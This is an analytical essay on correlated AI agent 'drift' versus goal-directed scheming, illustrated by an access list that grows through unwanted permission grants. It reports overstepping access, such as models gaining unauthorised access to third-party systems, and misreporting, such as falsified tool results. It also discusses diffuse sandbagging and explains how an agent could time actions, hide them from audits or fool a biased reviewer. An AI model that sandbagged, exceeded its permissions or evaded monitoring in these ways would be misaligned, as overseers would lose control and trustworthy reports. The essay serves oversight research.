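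Anthropic also considers *diffuse sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately works below its ability on safety research by writing buggy code, running slow experiments or pursuing poor ideas. The gap between its performance on safety research and on other work matters because a model that was equally careless at everything would slow all research alike. Such a gap could appear without intent. Anthropic trains its models on varied coding and machine-learning tasks whose results are easy to check, but not directly on tasks specific to safety. If the skill transferred incompletely, every run would do somewhat worse at safety research, and this ordinary error would look like sandbagging from outside. Anthropic has seen similar improvement on evaluations of both kinds of work, which is some evidence against a large gap.

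Modest correction can limit a steady drift. At a thousand runs a day, the agent from the earlier example adds about 60 surplus entries a month. If a monthly audit deletes half of the surplus, the list eventually has about 120 surplus entries before each audit and 60 after, and never reaches 1,000. An agent that wanted a longer list could find out which entries the audit overlooked and add more of those.

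### A bacterium and a speck of dust

The bacterium *E. coli* can move steadily towards food even though its path is largely random. Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single cells in three dimensions in 1972 and found that a cell swims fairly straight for about a second, tumbles briefly, then sets off in a new direction that it barely controls. When the concentration of food is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so it swims for longer in directions that bring it closer to the food.

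In a simplified version, the cell moves along a line at 20 micrometres per second and is equally likely to set off either way after a tumble. If its runs last 10% longer than average towards the food and 10% shorter away from it, its average velocity is 2 micrometres per second towards the food. A speck of dust in a gentle current could have the same average velocity and the same scatter, and a record of positions would not distinguish them. An experimenter could tell them apart by moving the food to the other side. The cell's average velocity would reverse, while the dust's would stay the same.

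Each run of the company's agent is more like the bacterium, because it checks whether its job is progressing and changes what it does accordingly. But no run measures the excess length of the access list or acts to keep it growing. Similarly, bacteria swimming towards food might stir up a current that carries a speck of dust along. The dust would drift because of many goal-directed movements, none of which was aimed at moving it.

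### Four marks of a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to decide when talk of goals is justified. We take the *intentional stance* towards something when we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will act to satisfy those desires. For Dennett, the stance is justified if it predicts behaviour that we could not easily predict otherwise. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is fails this test, because we already expect the lectern to stay there.

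A single run easily passes this test. Assuming that it wants to finish its job lets us predict much of what it will try when something blocks it. For all the runs together, "they want a longer list" predicts that the list will grow, but so does "they add 0.002 entries per run on average". Attributing a goal to the runs together is useful only if it correctly predicts something more. If they were pursuing a goal, we would expect them to find another route when blocked, try harder when resisted, choose when to act, and hide what they were doing.

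| What the company does | A constant push | Runs that grant whatever access blocks them | A goal of lengthening the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks the list | Growth stops | Runs get access in other ways | Runs look for a way round the lock |
| Deletes surplus entries | Growth continues at the same rate | Growth speeds up for a while | Runs make up the loss, even with useless entries |
| Watches some periods more closely | No change | No change | More additions when nobody is watching |
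| Asks why an entry was added | No reason to mislead | Usually the job | A cover story where someone might check |

The middle column shows how runs without a common goal can look as if they share one. For instance, if the company locks the list, a blocked run may borrow a password. The company could tell the difference by looking at jobs with no missing permissions, where only an agent that wanted a longer list for its own sake would still try to get past the lock.

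Deleting the surplus entries can also speed up growth, even though no run is resisting the correction, because it restores the obstacles. In the earlier case with 1,000 missing permissions to grant, a deletion after 500,000 runs would nearly triple the growth rate, from about 0.0007 entries per run back to 0.002. An agent with a goal would also replace deleted entries that no job needed.

Timing is the hardest of the four marks for a habit to imitate. If one run in 10,000 offers a chance to weaken the company's monitoring by adding an entry, there would be 50 chances in 500,000 runs. An agent with a goal could take all 50 and otherwise behave perfectly. An agent that adds unwanted entries in 1.1% of runs, whatever the stakes, would make 5,500 additions but take an average of only about 0.5 of the 50 chances. The habit would do better if the monitoring itself often blocked jobs. In general,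 though, a drift is suited to harm that consists of many small, interchangeable changes, and is a very inefficient way to make a few specific ones.

Changes can also look deliberately concealed when they weren't, because audits that delete the obvious surplus entries leave only the obscure ones. Better evidence of concealment would come from the runs' reasoning and from whether they behave differently when monitored. In February, Anthropic knew of no misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model apparently tried to obscure its actions from a monitor that could read its reasoning. The model did sometimes falsify the results of tools that had failed during difficult tasks, but this deception served the task at hand, as in the middle column.

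### Large drift is detectable

A drift large enough to stand out from scatter has a weakness that a careful schemer lacks. Suppose someone records the displacement of every run and calculates the average. If the true average is m, the recorded one will be close to m, with a standard error of s/√N. The usual test of whether an average differs from zero divides it by its standard error:

m / (s/√N) = √N × m/s

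The ratio of drift to scatter in the list itself is

Nm / (s√N) = √N × m/s

The ratio of drift to scatter is also the number of standard errors between the measured drift and zero. If the drift is ten times the scatter, anyone with the record can therefore detect it at ten standard errors. In the access-list example, the ratio reaches 3 after 45,000 runs, or about a month and a half. The list then has about 90 surplus entries, so the company could find the tendency long before there were 1,000.

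If the runs are independent, a drift in one recorded variable can't be both decisive and statistically invisible. A drift several times larger than the scatter would be detectable in the record, while chance alone could have moved the list as far as a drift smaller than the scatter. By contrast, an agent that acts only on its 50 best opportunities may do great harm while barely changing the average.

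The recorder can use a random sample of runs. The ratio is proportional to the square root of the fraction sampled, so with a tenth of 500,000 runs it would still be about 3.2, but with a hundredth it would be only 1. In February, Anthropic's automatic monitoring of its coding agents covered at least 10% of most employees' prompts, which would be enough to detect a tendency of this size. But the monitoring looked for signs of bad behaviour in individual sessions, so someone would have to calculate an average direction separately.

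Detecting the drift also depends on who has the data. If ten million runs are divided equally among 2,000 companies, the weaker tendency from earlier, which averages 0.0002 entries per run, adds about one surplus entry to each company's list. Each company's ratio is then 0.1, far too small to detect. A developer who could pool all the records would have a ratio of about 4.5.

The harder requirement is knowing which changes are unwanted. Suppose correct edits add an entry in 10% of runs and remove one in another 10%. Someone who recorded only the list's length would see much more variation, and the ratio after 500,000 runs would fall from 10 to 3. If the company was also hiring, so that correct edits added an entry in 10.2% of runs and removed one in 9.8%, the list would grow by 2,000 entries from correct edits and 1,000 from unwanted ones, and its length alone would not show how much of the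 growth was unwanted.

Martell's company has the same problem. Comparing the scores of 250 men and 250 women in a single round would show a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, but an observer would still have to know that the two groups were equally good at their jobs, which was true by design in the simulation. Anthropic had this difficulty with diffuse sandbagging. Research areas differ so much in difficulty and infrastructure that it was not confident that unusually poor results in one area would reveal a model's lack of effort.

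### Whether anyone keeps count

One reply is that a detectable drift can go unnoticed for months because nobody looks for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had the transcripts all along. In a letter to the company, the office of Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, noted that the earliest case disclosed by then had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI reported a similar failure. The office saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

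The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up no other incidents of similar or greater severity. A developer can therefore search a very large record once it has a reason to, but the break-ins to real systems had not by themselves prompted a search, and a few excess permissions would be even less likely to prompt one.

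Another reply is that a reviewer may share the tendency it is supposed to measure, particularly if it is the same model. Suppose the reviewer in the access-list example also finds broad access reasonable, so it misses 30% of the unwanted additions but only 10% of the unwanted removals. The average displacement it records is

0.7 × 0.011 − 0.9 × 0.009 = −0.0004

After 500,000 runs, the list is about 1,000 entries too long, but it appears from the reviewer's record to be 200 entries too short. A larger sample would only make the company more confident in the mistaken belief that the list is too short.

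Anthropic tested for a related problem by telling models that they were grading their own work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself modestly on ambiguous questions of quality, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively no such preference. These results are reassuring about favouritism but less informative about shared habits, since a reviewer that doesn't favour the agent could still agree with it about what counts as reasonable access. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the one it watches, ideally from a different family. But models from different developers also share some errors, so a simple program that counts unused permissions may be an even better check.

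### What the risk reports assume

In February 2026, Anthropic assessed eight routes to catastrophe by how often a model would have to misbehave and how hard the most difficult step would be. Diffuse sandbagging is the route most like drift because it would take a great many easy actions, whereas a model copying its own weights to an outside server would take a few very difficult ones. Anthropic mainly argues from its safeguards that a model would probably be caught before it completed a series of subtle and difficult steps, but acknowledges in a footnote that this doesn't directly address simple misaligned actions spread over many runs. For diffuse sandbagging, Anthropic rated monitoring as weak protection and relied mostly on evidence that the model had no inclination to sandbag often.

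Anthropic also reasoned that the more a route to harm required misbehaviour in independent contexts, the more it would expect to see consistent dangerous goals. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic similarly gave its strongest reassurance about harm that needs sustained execution, and less about one-off actions. A shared habit is an exception to this reasoning, because it can produce frequent misbehaviour in many contexts without any goal.

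In Anthropic's defence, habits this frequent ought to show up in testing, and some did. Opus 4.6 was sometimes overeager, and it pursued strongly worded instructions too aggressively. Anthropic attributed both habits to the simple goal of completing assigned tasks and thought them unlikely to contribute to any of the eight routes. If drift is dangerous, the danger could come from habits like these, which developers have already seen and decided to tolerate.

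The August report argues separately that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that catastrophic harm from diffuse sandbagging is likely to be mitigated. Anthropic gives the sandbagging claim less than a page, compared with about six for other reversible threats. For those threats, it argues roughly that a model would have to try many times and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. thezvi doubts that a dangerous attempt would look different from the misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. This objection is especially strong for drift, because a single surplus permission is almost no evidence about the average.

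thezvi expects monitors to catch conscious sandbagging eventually, but not poor work that results from a lack of motivation. Such work already exists to some extent, in thezvi's view, though its effects are probably too small to be a serious problem yet. thezvi also criticises the focus on intended harm, since the failures at OpenAI that led up to the Hugging Face attack did mostly incidental damage, some of it to the training process itself.

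METR had raised a similar concern in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its main disagreement with the pilot report was that "instinctual" misaligned reasoning could go unnoticed in Anthropic's evaluations. Anthropic conceded a version of this in February, saying that a model might sandbag without reasoning about it when both the incentive and the best method are obvious. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would then miss it.

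METR's review of the August report was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Limited capabilities protect well against routes that need difficult actions, but less well against drift, since granting one overly broad permission takes no unusual skill. Limited capabilities may still help indirectly, because people check the work of a model they can't fully rely on.

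Anderson considers correlated failures less dangerous than coordinated scheming, much as Sohl-Dickstein considers incoherent failure preferable. Comparing habits with goals supports that ranking, because habitual misbehaviour isn't strategically timed and leaves a statistical trace. Anderson still thinks that developers and outside reviewers underestimate correlated failures. Anderson finds the August report's judgements of present risk broadly reasonable, but expects many of its arguments to fail as models become more capable, especially if developers train more agents to work in groups.
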